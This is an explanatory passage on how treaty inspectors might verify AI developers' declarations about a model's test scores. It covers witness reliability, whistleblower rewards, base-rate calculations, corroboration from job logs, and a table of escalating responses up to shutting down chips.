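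An evaluator who works beside a company's staff for years may come to share their loyalties. She might also hesitate to accuse its executives of lying if she expected to apply for a job there later. A verifier could move its evaluators between companies every year or two, although each would then need time to learn how the new company worked.

### When to believe a witness

Suppose an employee tells an inspector that Heron scored 61. The inspector should first ask how she knows. If she ran the test, she can give its date, the checkpoint and the tools used. If a colleague told her, her account is hearsay, and she may have misheard the number or confused Heron with another model. Hearsay can still be useful if it leads the inspector to the colleague. But if three people heard the score from the same evaluator, their accounts come from one source, and inspectors who don't ask each of them how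 they know could overestimate their evidence.

Two honest witnesses could also disagree about what the score means. The evaluator might think that 61 is the best measure of Heron's ability, while her manager might believe that the test used tools no real attacker would have. Inspectors can establish that the test took place, that it produced a score of 61, and that both people knew this before June 30 without deciding who is right. If they ask about those facts separately from the witnesses' opinions, they may find that the two accounts agree on everything the treaty requires the company to declare.

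Rewards could persuade more employees to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects with their help. It has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher. At the lowest rate, a $20 million penalty would earn a whistleblower $2 million, about as much as Kokotajlo put at risk. Baker and colleagues recognise that such sums could tempt employees to invent allegations, and suggest paying only when inspectors can confirm the claim independently.

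This rule would also discourage some honest people. An evaluator who thought inspectors had an even chance of confirming her story would expect an average of $1 million from that reward, but she might be certain to lose her job. A treaty might therefore have to compensate people who lost their jobs after making a report in good faith, even if inspectors never confirmed it.

Some false reports would be unrelated to rewards. An employee might make one because they resent a manager or misunderstood a test. A rival state could also pay someone to make an allegation to get inspectors into a competitor's offices.

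A company could prepare its staff for interviews without telling them to lie. Lawyers often advise witnesses to answer only the question and not to guess, and an honest evaluator who follows that advice could seem evasive. Inspectors should be more suspicious if several people use the same unusual phrase or remember the same minor detail, particularly if they can't explain how it fits with the rest of their work. Inspectors could test a prepared story with questions that staff are unlikely to have rehearsed, such as who repaired the test software when it failed.

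If violations are rare, even sincere reports may be wrong more often than right. Suppose 100 of 2,000 declarations are false. With the 13% chance of disclosure from the first interview plan, inspectors would hear true reports about 13 of the false declarations. If 5% of the 1,900 honest declarations also drew a mistaken or dishonest report, inspectors would have reports against another 95. Only 13 of the 108 declarations with a report against them, or about 12%, would be false.

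Corroboration could raise the chance that a reported declaration is false. Suppose that inspectors check the job logs and find an unexplained test for 80% of the false declarations and 10% of the honest ones. About ten false declarations and ten honest ones would then have both a report and an unexplained test against them, so a declaration with both would have roughly a 50% chance of being false. If stricter rules on rewards had also reduced mistaken and dishonest reports from 5% to 1%, the chance would be about 85%. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the reports and the logs are independent, which they would not be if the employee reported because she had seen the same log.

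Inspectors need less certainty for some steps than for others. Baker and colleagues list increasingly forceful responses to ambiguous evidence, and inspectors could use these responses with Heron.

| What inspectors have | A proportionate response |
|---|---|
| A rumour that Heron did unusually well in a test | Ask the company for clarification, and look for someone with first-hand knowledge |
| An evaluator's own account, with a date and a checkpoint | Begin a focused investigation: request the job logs for that month and interview more of the evaluation staff |
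| Her account and a matching test with no reported score | Use more intrusive methods, such as reading the transcripts or inspecting files that the company would normally keep confidential |
| The same evidence, and signs of an immediate danger | Demand that the company turn off some or all of its chips during the investigation |

A focused investigation would be a reasonable response to one witness's detailed account, because it would disrupt the company little if she were wrong. For a more intrusive inspection, a treaty could require either a matching record or a second witness who had learned of the result independently. It could also treat a company's refusal to produce the job logs as grounds for inspection, since otherwise the company could prevent corroboration by withholding them.

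Turning off the chips would stop any violation on the company's declared clusters, but it could also halt months of lawful work, so Baker and colleagues would reserve it for extreme cases. They also suggest partial penalties when the evidence remains unclear, so that a party could not get away with a large violation by splitting it into several doubtful ones. Heron's developer might argue that it had made one honest mistake about elicitation, but inspectors would have less reason to accept this if they had heard the same explanation for three earlier models.
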